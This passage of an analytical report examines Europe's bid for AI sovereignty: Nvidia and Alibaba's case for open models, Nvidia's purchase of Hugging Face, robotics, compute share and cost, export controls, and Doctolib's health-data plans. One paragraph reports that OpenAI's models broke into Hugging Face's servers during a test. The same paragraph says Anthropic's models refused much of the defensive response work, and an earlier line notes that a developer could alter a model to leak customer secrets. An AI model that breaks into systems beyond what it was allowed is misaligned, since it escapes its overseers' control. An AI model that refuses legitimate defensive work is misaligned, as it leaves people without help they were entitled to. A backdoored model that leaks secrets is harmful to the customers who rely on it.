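Six days before Huang spoke in Paris, the chairman of another foreign supplier gave Europe much the same advice. Joe Tsai of the Chinese technology group Alibaba told a conference in Turin on 7 October that open source was "the only way to go" for European independence (Constantin, *Joe Tsai*, 2026). Tsai argued that no country wants to rely entirely on another's technology, because a change of government could end the supply. He wanted Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and train models on its industrial data, according to IT之家's *阿里巴巴蔡崇信：开源是欧洲发展AI的最佳选择* (2026).

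Alibaba has plenty to gain from this. It publishes the Qwen family of open models and sells cloud computing. Two weeks before the speech, Euronews' *Alibaba to open new cloud regions in Finland, Netherlands and Turkey* (2026) covered its expansion in and around Europe. Tsai's warning about changes of government also applies to China. A company can keep using a Chinese model it has already downloaded, but Beijing could stop Alibaba from publishing the next one. Stock made this point to Nolan when he argued for Mistral over its Chinese rivals. He also warned that a developer could alter a model to leak a customer's secrets.

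Dina, writing for The Next Web, objects that neither Huang nor Tsai is European and that both sell what they recommend. He argues that open weights make the model cheaper but leave the hardware bill "exactly where it was, which is with Nvidia". This describes Nvidia's interest well but is a weaker argument against open models, because customers of closed models pay for hardware too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices have to cover computing, research and any profit. With an open model, several hosts can offer the same weights and compete on price.

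Hardware costs can also fall. If a developer halves the tokens needed for a task, the same GPUs can do about twice as much work. Customers may then give the model more to do, in which case Nvidia loses nothing, but the customers still get more for their money.

Open weights in principle allow a customer to leave Nvidia, because engineers can adapt a model to run on other chips. This is hard because most AI programmers depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, which ties them to its hardware. ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba targets Nvidia’s dominant software ecosystem with open-source AI stack* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chip unit published its own software in July 2026, free to developers abroad, in the hope of loosening that tie. European companies would still need a supply of suitable chips and engineers willing to switch, so for now Dina is right that the customer still pays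 Nvidia.

Open models also protect their users from losing access, which matters more to some customers than price. In June 2026 an American export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend two of its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. Stock told Nolan that business continuity had become the most common request from Mistral's customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries. Nobody else can switch off a model that a bank runs on its own machines, although the bank still depends on an American company for new chips.

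Refusals can be a problem too. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face's engineers tried to use Anthropic's models in their response, but the models refused much of the work because of their safety rules. The engineers finished the job with an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The incident, as Nolan describes it, is probably the best practical argument for Huang's position, although the model that helped was Chinese, not European.

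### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Two months after the break-in, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. The price was exactly $12,930,300,000, apparently as a joke, since 129303 is the hugging-face emoji's decimal Unicode number. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the price at about 86 times the company's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year. Nvidia is clearly paying for the platform's position rather than its current income.

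According to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, and over 200,000 companies use it to find, test and adapt them. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 there. A European company that followed Huang's advice would probably start on a platform that Nvidia is about to own.

Huang promised that the platform would stay open to every developer, cloud company and type of chip, and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. Nvidia has good reason to keep this promise, because developers could move their models elsewhere if it tried to shut out rivals. Gradual favouritism would be harder to spot. The owner of such a platform decides which models appear first in a search, which instructions come with them and which chips its engineers support best. Even on an open platform, most people will choose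 Nvidia if a model runs with one click on its GPUs but takes a week of work to run on a competitor's.

Nvidia also makes its own models. According to Huang's announcement, it has more than 500 models and more than 250 datasets on Hugging Face and is the platform's largest contributor. With the "sovereign" package from Berlin, a ministry could get the model, the platform and the GPUs from Nvidia alone. This would be convenient, and the ministry could still inspect the weights or move them to another host. But it would have less reason to choose Mistral, so Nvidia is now competing with a company it partly owns.

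### Robots and "physical AI"

Robotics gives Europe a different way into the race. Huang expects "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines, to be Nvidia's next huge market, led by humanoid robots. In Berlin he said that no other region had devoted itself to precise electronic and mechanical systems as Europe has, according to KSL's *Nvidia's Huang hails Europe's AI potential, flanked by robot ducks* (2026). According to trend.at, he argued that the resulting skills and data are an excellent basis for physical AI.

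The point about data is more important. Developers of language models could start with trillions of words from the internet, but there is no comparable store of data on how hard to grip a glass bottle or how a worn bearing vibrates. Robot makers have to collect this data from real machines or from people guiding robots by hand, or generate it in a simulation. Simulations always differ a little from reality, so a robot trained in one may fail when its real joints are slightly loose. Precisely built machines behave more like their simulated versions, so good mechanical engineering makes the AI easier to train.

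Open models are useful here too. A robot on a production line cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre, so at least part of its model has to run on a computer in the robot or nearby. Manufacturers may also be unwilling to send detailed production records to an outside AI developer.

Huang backed the argument with money and products. Besides the October stakes in Genesis AI and Agile Robots, Nvidia owns part of Neura Robotics, another German robot maker. Nvidia and Agile Robots have also developed the Agile One SN, a humanoid about 1.4 metres tall that weighs 43 kilograms. Its mechanics, sensors and software are already matched, so developers can immediately start training it for a task. Agile Robots plans to start production late in 2026 and make 1,000 to 2,000 small humanoids the following year. But trend.at describes the Agile One SN as mainly a machine for research laboratories,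 so even sales on this scale would be weak evidence of demand from factories.

Carmakers could bring in larger numbers sooner. In Berlin, Huang presented Hyperion, a ready-made set of hardware and software for self-driving vehicles, which Volkswagen, Volvo and Mercedes-Benz are due to use. McHugh reports that Ola Källenius, the head of Mercedes-Benz, said the technology could bring deaths caused by human error "down to zero". Mercedes has not achieved this; Källenius was expressing a hope for a time when cars drive themselves completely.

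Huang appeared on stage with several Microducks, 25-centimetre walking robots that the French start-up Pollen Robotics had developed with Hugging Face. When he told them to take a nap, three fell over at once and the fourth needed more prompting. Later, one of them faced the wrong way as he finished his speech, KSL reports. These toy robots are a poor guide to the performance of German factory robots, but reliability is a serious problem for the whole field. A robot that carries out 99% of its instructions correctly and receives 1,000 in a shift makes ten mistakes, and each one may stop a production line.

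China is the bigger difficulty for Huang's argument. Its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world total, while European factories installed about 85,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. Chinese manufacturers supplied most of the robots installed in China. Tsai made the same case for industrial data in Turin as Huang did in Berlin, but he started with the value of data from Chinese factories. He then noted that many European countries still had a large industrial base. Industrial data may give Europe an advantage over the United States, but Europe is unlikely to have more of it than China.

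European companies have also sold some of their best-known robot businesses. The Chinese appliance maker Midea took control of Germany's KUKA in 2017, and the Swiss-Swedish group ABB agreed in October 2025 to sell its robotics division to SoftBank of Japan. The engineers and many of the factories are still in Europe, which supports Huang's view that the skills are there. But foreign owners will decide where much of the profit goes and who can train models on the data.

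## Computing power: what Europe has and what it would need

Open models and robots both need GPUs, and Europe has few. According to McHugh, Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States has 75%. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, president of the investment firm General Catalyst, said before Huang's Berlin speech that "the big bottleneck is compute". Nvidia's message in Berlin was that Europe had to produce AI as well as consume it, according to the analyst Jason Tsai in *Nvidia DSX POD challenges traditional AI data center construction* (2026). Europe would need many more data centres to produce AI.

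Huang said in Paris that Nvidia had already invested in every layer of Europe's AI infrastructure. Its publicly known investments cover most of his five layers, from Nscale's data centres to Mistral's models and Doctolib's software. None of the European companies known to have taken Nvidia's money generates electricity or runs a power grid. Several of Europe's data-centre projects have stalled over energy, the bottom layer.

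### What he launched in Stockholm and Berlin

Sferical One, the Swedish supercomputer that Huang helped to launch on 15 October, belongs to AstraZeneca (drugs), Ericsson (telecoms), Saab (defence), SEB (banking) and Wallenberg Investments. Huang told the audience that Sweden had always built big things, according to Evertiq's *Svenska industrijättar lanserar Sferical One, en gemensam AI-superdator* (2026).

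Sferical One is small by the standards of the AI industry. It has 16 racks with 1,152 GPUs, according to ServerNews' *В Швеции появился суперкомпьютер Sferical One на базе NVIDIA DGX GB300* (2026). Mistral used more than three times as many to train Large 4. Sferical One has plenty for adapting a finished model, and DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA CEO and Sweden's Technology Leaders Discuss Compute's Next Chapter* (2026) describes researchers customising Nvidia's Nemotron models on it. Telecompaper's *Swedish sovereign AI supercomputer Sferical One launches formally* reports that the machine had already been running since late summer.

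The data centre in a box from Berlin, which Nvidia calls the DSX Pod, is a reference design for other manufacturers to build from, according to LeMagIT's *DSX Pod* (2026). Each Pod holds seven racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system, or 504 GPUs, with their cooling and electrical equipment. Nvidia says the Pod cuts installation from about six months to two weeks, but ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026) points out that this applies only to a site the owner has already prepared.

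Preparing the site is the slow part of building a data centre in Europe. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote in a September 2026 essay that a data centre takes 24 months to build in the United States and 42 in Germany, mainly because permits and grid connections take longer there (summarised in 冯, 2026, *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*). Even if the Pod saved its full five and a half months, a German data centre would still take about three years.

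### How researchers estimate Europe's share

The 5% figure probably comes from an estimate that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, made in May 2025, 17 months before Huang spoke. Draghi used the figure in September, and *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from the Japanese bank MUFG, gives the full split: 75% for the United States, 15% for China, under 5% for the European Union and 5% for everyone else. MUFG credits the US Federal Reserve and Epoch AI, and its American and Chinese shares match Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. Because the split puts Britain, Norway and Switzerland under "everyone else", Europe as a whole has somewhat more than the EU's share.

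For that count, Epoch AI listed every large GPU cluster it could find, multiplied the number of chips in each by their speed, and added up the results by country. The method misses whatever owners keep secret, and Epoch AI estimated at the time that its list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Publicly funded supercomputers are easy to find because their owners publish the details, and Europe has many of them, so the count may have overstated Europe's share.

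Epoch AI now also uses customs and production records, according to its *Geopolitics of AI*. Trade records give a good idea of where advanced AI chips go, because factories in Taiwan package nearly all of them. By this method, the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of what buyers added in the first half of 2026, according to 蕃新聞's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are slower. Europe, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and the rest of the world share the remaining 18% or so of computing power.

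Customs records have a different weakness, because a chip may cross several borders inside a half-built server before anyone switches it on. Still, two different methods both put the US share at nearly three quarters of the total, and the newer one suggests that the US lead is growing.

Some of the AI chips in Europe belong to US companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

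Europe does not necessarily need the very largest sites, which matter mainly for training the strongest models. Most AI runs at smaller sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so biggest AI data centres, including those still under construction, are equivalent to about 27% of the compute in use worldwide.

### What a cluster needs in power and money

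A simple formula gives the electricity supply a cluster needs:

facility power = number of GPUs × power per GPU × cooling overhead

The power per GPU has to include its share of the server around it. A rack of the Nvidia system in Sferical One holds 72 GPUs and draws roughly 137 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per GPU. Cooling and electrical losses add perhaps 20% in a modern building, so the overhead is 1.2. A cluster of 4,000 GPUs would therefore need 4,000 × 1.9 × 1.2 = 9,120 kilowatts, or about 9 megawatts, close to the 10 megawatts that Mistral reported for the cluster that trained Large 4. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 228 megawatts.

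Huang told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including the chips. That is $50 million to $60 million per megawatt. The table applies both estimates to four sizes of cluster.

| Size of cluster | GPUs | Power needed | Estimated cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sferical One | 1,152 | 2.6 MW | $130 million to $160 million |
| Mistral's training cluster | 4,000 | 9.1 MW | $460 million to $550 million |
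| Deutsche Telekom's industrial AI centre | 10,000 | 23 MW | $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion |
| A cluster for a leading model | 100,000 | 228 MW | $11 billion to $14 billion |

The $1.1 billion that Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced for their centre is at the bottom of the estimated range, which makes sense because some of the centre's GPUs are a smaller type. The estimate seems good enough for comparing projects, though a large buyer might negotiate a discount and a company that already owns a suitable building would pay less.

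Nvidia's entire $10 billion for Europe would not pay for one cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

### What Europe is running and planning

The EU has its own "AI factory" programme, but it uses the term differently from Nvidia. An EU AI factory is a publicly funded supercomputing centre that gives researchers and start-ups computing time and technical help. The EU had selected 19 by October 2025. The EU and national governments buy the supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. EuroHPC's most powerful machine, JUPITER in western Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. A year later, it opened Arrhenius in Sweden, which it classes as mid-range (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Scientists also need these machines for work such as climate modelling.

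The planned "gigafactories" are closer to what Huang has in mind. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four sites, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. Split among five sites, the fund would come to €4 billion each, little more than a third of the cost in the table, so other investors would have to provide most of the money. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. Even at the American pace of 24 months, a gigafactory started in early 2026 would not open until 2028.

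Private plans are much larger. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* adds up the known and announced AI data centres in Europe that need at least 10 megawatts. It projects a total of about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031. Most of today's capacity is in the Nordic countries, but by 2031 France would have 37% of the total, and Norway and Germany 9% each. The forecast includes sites of about a gigawatt in France and Portugal.

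Europe 2031 assumes, optimistically, that companies will build most of what they have announced. The extra 19 gigawatts would cost about $1 trillion at Huang's price per gigawatt.

The best-known French project is a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Its backers, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, the French state bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia, announced it in May 2025 with a planned opening in 2028. Mistral is also putting €1.2 billion into a data centre in Sweden, according to a ServerNews headline. In October, the French cloud company Scaleway announced a Swedish supercomputer that will use GPUs from Nvidia's American rival AMD, according to Radar Digital's *Scaleway announces AMD AI supercomputer in Sweden*.

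Mistral wants a gigawatt of capacity by 2030, about a hundred times the power of the cluster that trained Large 4. At Huang's price this would cost at least $50 billion, many times the €3 billion in Mistral's latest funding round. The company will need to borrow most of the money or persuade others to build the data centres.

### Huang's promise of June 2025

At VivaTech, Huang promised to raise Europe's AI computing capacity "by a factor of 10" in two years, by June 2027, according to AFP. King and Berthelot (2025), in *Nvidia CEO*, reported him saying that more than 20 AI factories were in development, several of them larger than a gigawatt. Five would be gigafactories with hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Techzine's *Jensen Huang*.

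Europe's share of global AI computing capacity would slip from 5% to about 4.6% if its capacity grew tenfold in two years, as Huang forecasts, and the world kept growing at its recent pace. Global capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which compounds to nearly elevenfold over two years.

Growth in global AI computing capacity may be slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity also grew at that rate, it would rise about sixfold in two years. Under Huang's forecast, Europe's share would then rise to 8%, which would still leave it far behind.

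On the day of the speech, NVIDIA (2025) promised Europe more than 3,000 exaflops of computing power from its Blackwell systems. An exaflop here is a billion billion calculations a second. GPUs calculate faster at lower precision, so this would take about 150,000 GPUs at the lowest precision and 300,000 at the next level up. The three largest projects with published numbers account for 42,000 GPUs.

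| Project | Announced in June 2025 | Known to be running by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's cloud in France, first phase | 18,000 Grace Blackwell "systems" | At least 4,000 GPUs |
| Nebius and Nscale in Britain, first phase | 14,000 GPUs | Unclear |
| Industrial AI centre in Germany | 10,000 GPUs | About 10,000 GPUs |

The German centre, which Deutsche Telekom opened in Munich in February 2026, is the clearest success. NVIDIA called it the country's largest AI deployment. Mistral's figure is a minimum, because the company may be running more GPUs than it used to train Large 4. Sixteen months into Huang's two years, at least a third of the 42,000 were running. Some of the others are probably on order, but customers rarely publish their orders, and a company can order chips long before it has a building for them.

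A rough calculation for the whole continent also suggests that Europe is behind schedule. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on an older Nvidia GPU. If that was the total at the end of 2025, the world had about 9.4 million in June 2025, and Europe's 5% share was about 470,000. The 2 gigawatts that Europe 2031 expects by the end of 2026 could power 1.3 million H100s, or newer GPUs equivalent to as many as 2.2 million. Europe's compute would then have grown three- to fivefold in a year and a half, but steady progress towards Huang's target would have required about sixfold growth.

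The margin of error is wide, and several big openings in early 2027 could close the gap. But Huang's target is about 4.7 million H100-equivalents, and even 300,000 Blackwell GPUs would add only about 750,000. Most of the increase has to come from projects outside Nvidia's list, including the American cloud companies' own data centres.

### Why building takes so long

In London, Huang complained that Britain had a million reasons to win and always found a reason not to, according to *黄仁勋与德拉吉警告欧洲AI掉队* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Nscale's data centre in Essex faces a real obstacle, though. Nscale planned to open the site, which the government had called Britain's largest sovereign AI data centre, in 2027, but it cannot get a grid connection until after 2030. Microsoft, which was going to be the main customer, pulled out in October 2026.

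A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, and few local grids were designed to supply that much. The grid company may have to build a substation and many kilometres of high-voltage line, each with its own permits, while other applicants wait in the same queue. Huxiu puts the wait in Europe at seven to ten years and reports that Amazon cancelled a €300 million investment in AI servers in Dublin because the grid could not support it. Permits can stop a project even where electricity is plentiful. In Finland, work on a Google data centre stopped over the clearing of forest.

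France, unlike some European countries, has a surplus of electricity. Nuclear reactors produced about two thirds of its electricity in 2024, and it exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, according to the grid operator RTE. That is equivalent to a constant supply of 10 gigawatts. If France gets 37% of Europe 2031's 21 gigawatts, its data centres will need nearly 8, which the surplus could in principle cover. But its neighbours would then have to replace electricity they now buy from France, and the surplus shrinks on cold winter evenings, when French homes use a lot of electric heating. Data centres also need grid connections, so the state-owned utility EDF has offered developers land beside its own power stations, where connections already exist.

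High electricity prices are a smaller obstacle than delays. Huxiu reports that electricity in the EU costs two to three times as much as in the United States. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs running all year would use about 2 terawatt-hours. At an illustrative $120 per megawatt-hour in Europe and $50 in the United States, the European owner would pay $240 million a year instead of $100 million. The extra $140 million is much less than the cost of the cluster itself, which is at least $11 billion, or more than $2 billion a year if spread over five years.

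According to Huxiu, Huang claims that opening a one-gigawatt data centre three months late costs $10 billion in lost revenue. At that rate, the same delay would cost the 228-megawatt cluster $2.3 billion, about 16 times the extra $140 million a year that European electricity costs. Huang has an interest in making customers hurry, and his figure holds only if they can sell all their capacity immediately. But even if it were ten times too high, the delay would cost $230 million, still more than a year's extra electricity costs.

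Draghi puts more emphasis on energy costs, writing that high electricity prices make a data centre at least twice as expensive to build and run in parts of Europe as in China, though only about a tenth more expensive in Sweden. The comparison presumably leaves out the chips, which account for most of the cost and are priced about the same everywhere.

His more original point is about demand. Investors will pay for a data centre only if customers have signed long contracts for its capacity. American cloud companies and AI developers can sign them, but in Europe demand is spread over millions of companies. Even large ones tend to buy computing power a year at a time because they do not know how quickly they will adopt AI. Neoclouds in Europe, such as Nscale, therefore sell most of their capacity to American buyers.

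Zu Fürstenberg and Draghi can both be right, because a start-up may urgently need GPUs this month and still be unable to promise a data-centre builder ten years of rent. Draghi wants companies to combine their orders into contracts large enough to borrow against. ASML, the consulting firm Capgemini and the travel-technology company Amadeus have already committed to buying computing power from Mistral for several years, to help pay for the gigawatt of capacity it plans.

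Sferical One's owners similarly share one machine that each might have struggled to keep busy alone. A few large companies can use 2.6 megawatts between them, but Europe would need nearly 400 times as much demand to use Mistral's gigawatt.

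## Sovereignty on American chips

The owners of Sferical One decide who uses the machine and what data goes into it, but all 1,152 of its GPUs came from an American company subject to American export law. Telecompaper still called it "sovereign" in a headline. Doctolib's chief executive used the same word in Paris for the medical AI his company is developing with Nvidia's help. Both projects are partly under European control and partly under American control.

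### What Huang means by sovereign AI

Basu describes sovereign AI as a way to free countries from American and Chinese technology giants. Taken literally, this would rule out buying from Nvidia, which is one of them. But Huang seems to mean the companies that sell access to finished models and cloud computing, such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

His earlier deals followed this pattern. According to FrenchWeb, the May 2025 agreement with Saudi Arabia's Humain included models, industrial software and training as well as GPUs. The South Korean plan of October 2025 was meant to support Korean models, factories and self-driving cars. Its 260,000 GPUs would be enough for more than two and a half of the EU's planned gigafactories.

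The Saudi deal also showed the limits of sovereignty built on American chips. Saudi Arabia had the money, land and electricity, but American exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips there. The US Commerce Department did not authorise sales to Humain until November 2025, six months after the deal was announced, when it allowed the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

South Korea is in a stronger position because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that Nvidia's GPUs need. Europe has something similar in ASML, the only manufacturer of the machines that print the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's.

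### Who controls each layer

JFD's *IA et autonomie européenne* (2026), a French study of European companies' dependence on foreign AI, describes an AI application as a chain with outside suppliers at every link. Huang's five layers, from energy to applications, do not include programming software, data or the law as separate layers, though all three affect who is in control.

The table assumes the most independent arrangement available to an ordinary company, in which a European firm has bought its own Nvidia GPUs, put them in a European-owned data centre and downloaded an open model such as Mistral's Large 4.

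| Layer | Who can switch it off | Who can inspect it | Who can raise its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nobody, as far as outsiders know; Nvidia or Washington can stop new deliveries | Nvidia; the firm can only test them from outside | Nvidia, at the next purchase |
| Programming software (CUDA) | Nobody, for copies already installed; Nvidia can stop updates | Nvidia in full, the firm in part | Nvidia |
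| Data centre | Its owner and the grid company | Its owner | Its owner and the electricity supplier |
| Model | Nobody, once the firm has the weights | Anyone can examine the weights; only Mistral knows all the training data | Nobody, for this version |
| Data | The firm, and people who withdraw their data | The firm, and the data centre's staff if the data is unencrypted | Outside suppliers of data, if the firm uses any |
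| Law | European courts and regulators; Washington, for American suppliers | European authorities; American ones, through American suppliers | Governments, through tariffs, taxes and the cost of compliance |

The firm's position is strongest in the model layer and weaker in software than the table suggests. An old copy of CUDA will keep running an old model, but new models often need new software, and a hospital or bank cannot safely go years without security updates. CUDA is free, but Nvidia also sells a supported package for businesses, at a list price of $4,500 per GPU per year in 2025. For the four B200s that run the compressed version of Large 4, that is $18,000 a year, about a tenth of the cost of renting them at the illustrative rate of $480 a day. Nvidia's licence also forbids users from reverse-engineering its software's output to make that output run on other companies' chips.

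Owning its chips gives a company time to respond if deliveries stop. A company that uses a closed model over the internet can lose access in a day, as Anthropic's customers found in June. If a company instead keeps its GPUs for five years and replaces a fifth of them every year, it would still have 80% of its capacity one year after deliveries stopped and 40% after three. It could not grow, and its competitors' newer chips would do the same work more cheaply, but three years may be long enough to move to another supplier.

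Renting removes most of this protection, because the cloud company can end the contract or raise the rent. The Cloud Act, a 2018 law, also lets American courts and investigators demand data from an American cloud company even if its servers are in Frankfurt.

### Doctolib's deal with Nvidia

Doctolib started in 2013 with online appointment diaries for doctors and raised its first €1 million the following February, according to FrenchWeb's *Nvidia investit dans DOCTOLIB* (2026). In March 2022 it announced €500 million in financing at a valuation of €5.8 billion, which Le Quotidien du Médecin called the highest of any French start-up.

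The share sale of April 2026 valued Doctolib 38% lower. Early investors sold to buyers including the family office of the German brothers Andreas and Thomas Strüngmann and the Maersk family's foundation. Family Office Hub's *Strüngmann Family Office Athos Acquires Stake in Doctolib* reports that Doctolib received no new money and its management blamed the lower price on the wider market for existing shares. That may be partly right, since buyers of existing shares often get a discount. Nvidia's price would be a better guide to the company's value, but it has not been disclosed.

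Nvidia's money will go into Doctolib's business. The extra staff will speed up work on the company's own models, according to Lecourrier.vn. Doctolib is building a personal health assistant for patients and assistants for doctors and nurses that will handle paperwork and clinical tasks. Stanislas Niox-Château, the chief executive, described the result as sovereign AI, trained from Doctolib's own models and data and under the company's control, although it would run on Nvidia's chips and use Nvidia's open software.

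Hesse (2026) reports in *NVIDIA investiert in Doctolib und beschleunigt KI-Entwicklung* that Doctolib has used Nvidia's technology for a year and will now get extra help training its models. Nvidia will have a minority stake and no seat on the board. Fernandez (2026) points out in *Nvidia et Doctolib*, a post on a Paris web agency's blog, that a minority investor can still negotiate a veto over some decisions, extra information or commercial commitments. A promise to keep buying Nvidia's chips would matter most for sovereignty. The two companies had published no such terms by 21 October.

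A month after the Paris event, the investment was still a pledge. Huang resigned in November, and for a few days French founders had to consider whether his promises would hold without him. Roxanne Varza of Station F, the start-up campus in Paris, said all four French pledges were intact, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s French investment pledges remain intact, Varza says* (2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November.

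### How independent Doctolib would be

Doctolib has a good case for sovereignty at the model layer. Journal du Net's *Nvidia entre au capital de Doctolib pour soutenir l'IA souveraine en santé* (2026) explains that its models would not depend on OpenAI or Anthropic. This is particularly useful in medicine, because when an outside developer replaces a model, the new version may answer the same clinical question differently, and Doctolib would have to retest its assistant on the developer's timetable. With its own weights, Doctolib can keep a version that works until it is ready to change it.

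It also keeps the data, at least as far as Nvidia is concerned. Fernandez found nothing in the official announcements that gives Nvidia access to medical records, and Nvidia does not need that access to sell GPUs.

The case against rests on the lower layers. Nvidia's specialists will help Doctolib build its models and will presumably recommend Nvidia's tools, which they know best. After two or three years, Doctolib may have a lot of code that runs well only on Nvidia's hardware. If AMD then offers cheaper chips, Doctolib will have to pay engineers to rewrite and retest that code in order to switch, and it will have to turn down Nvidia, one of its shareholders.

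On balance, Doctolib would be more independent than a company that rents a model from OpenAI. It would control how its assistant behaves, which is what patients and doctors will notice. Its dependence on Nvidia would mainly affect its costs and how fast it can expand. Still, "sovereign" is too strong for a system whose essential parts come from one foreign supplier.

### Whose data it is

Patients and their doctors entered the records that Niox-Château calls "our data". Many of those patients learned from an email on 8 July that Doctolib planned to use the records in an AI research programme with three French public institutions: Inria (computer science), Inserm (medical research) and Université Paris Cité. *Vos données Doctolib peuvent servir à un projet d'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the programme would include the health data of 50 million users unless they objected, and that the link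 for objecting was at the very bottom of the email. *Doctolib va mobiliser des données de santé pour son IA clinique* (24matins, 2026) explains that the programme covered adults, who had to refuse before training began in September. The deadline matters because removing one person's influence from a finished model usually requires retraining it.

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, France's human rights league, urged all patients to refuse. LDH (2026) objected that silence counted as agreement, even from someone who never opened the email. Doctolib's legal basis was a "legitimate interest" in research to improve care, and it said it was following a standard procedure of the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The league also argued that the data was only pseudonymised, meaning that a code replaced the patient's name but the rest of the record was kept. A date of birth, a rare disease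 and a few appointment dates may be enough to identify someone. The league would have preferred the health ministry or the social security system to run the research.

These objections are to Doctolib itself and would apply even if every chip in the project were French. The league's other complaint is about American control. Doctolib uses Amazon's servers, and Amazon is subject to the Cloud Act. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, considered this in March 2021, when Doctolib was handling bookings for Covid vaccinations. It refused to suspend the arrangement, partly because a third party in France held the encryption keys. But disk encryption protects stored data, and a GPU normally has to work on decrypted data to train a model. Doctolib therefore needs further safeguards if it trains on rented Amazon machines, though the problem largely goes away if it uses its own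 machines or a European company's.

At the end of November, Doctolib began asking users for two consents, one to keep their history of appointments and prescriptions, and the other for personalised reminders and its future AI assistant, according to Loupia (2026), in *Pourquoi Doctolib vous redemande votre accord pour garder votre historique*. Patients can book appointments without giving either. But if they refuse the first, Doctolib deletes their history after 30 days, as RTL's *Doctolib envoie un mail pour demander votre consentement* (2026) reports. This choice is clearer than the one in July, although the threat of losing their history will push many people to accept.

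France's competition authority fined Doctolib, a French company that supplies doctors, €4,665,000 for abusing its dominant position, partly because its contracts required subscribers to use only its services (Autorité de la concurrence's *The Autorité fines Doctolib €4,665,000 for abusing its dominant position*). Doctolib said it would appeal. Doctors who could not leave Doctolib gained little from its being French, except that a French authority could punish it.

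### What Washington can stop

American chip restrictions mainly target China, and European companies can buy Nvidia's newest systems. In January 2025, however, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have let France, Germany, Sweden and several other EU countries buy as many chips as they liked, but limited sales to Poland, Portugal and Greece. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply.

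The terms for China have changed even faster. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. By August it allowed them in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 for a 25% share. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that export controls can also apply to software.

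Under rules from 2023, American exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups. Germany's KUKA, which is owned by China's Midea, may therefore need permission to buy GPUs that a rival robot maker can order without it.

None of this affects chips that are already running, but that could change. ActuIA, a French site about AI, mentions a bill from the American congressman Bill Foster to stop chips being smuggled to China. The plans Foster described in 2025 included ways to check where a chip is and to stop an unlicensed one from starting up. Nvidia replied to such proposals that its GPUs had no "kill switch" and should not have one. If Congress required one, the first row of the table would change, and European buyers would lose the best argument for owning their hardware.

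A complete embargo on Europe is unlikely, since Nvidia would lose a large market and Europe might retaliate through ASML. A slow licence or a new limit during a trade dispute seems more likely, and could still cost a company a lot of money if it were halfway through building a data centre.

### Whether other chips would do

AMD is the most realistic alternative. Common programs for running open models, including vLLM, support its GPUs. Scaleway has chosen them for its Swedish supercomputer, and France's next big public supercomputer, Alice Recoque, is also due to use them. In 2025 the American start-up Zyphra trained a language model entirely on AMD chips, though at 8.3 billion parameters it was less than a hundredth the size of Large 4.

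Switching away from Nvidia's chips takes work even when the model is open. Mistral published the compressed version of its previous large model in NVFP4, a number format that Nvidia designed. AMD's chips use a different format, so engineers have to convert the weights and check that the model still answers as well as before. Somebody will probably do this for a widely used model and share the result, but a company with its own specialised model has to do the work itself.

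AMD is also American, so it helps a buyer worried about Nvidia's prices but not one worried about the US government. The same is true of the AI chips Google and Amazon design, which most customers rent through those companies' clouds. Buying Chinese chips would avoid American suppliers, but in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. A European bank with business in New York would be unlikely to take that risk to save money on computing.

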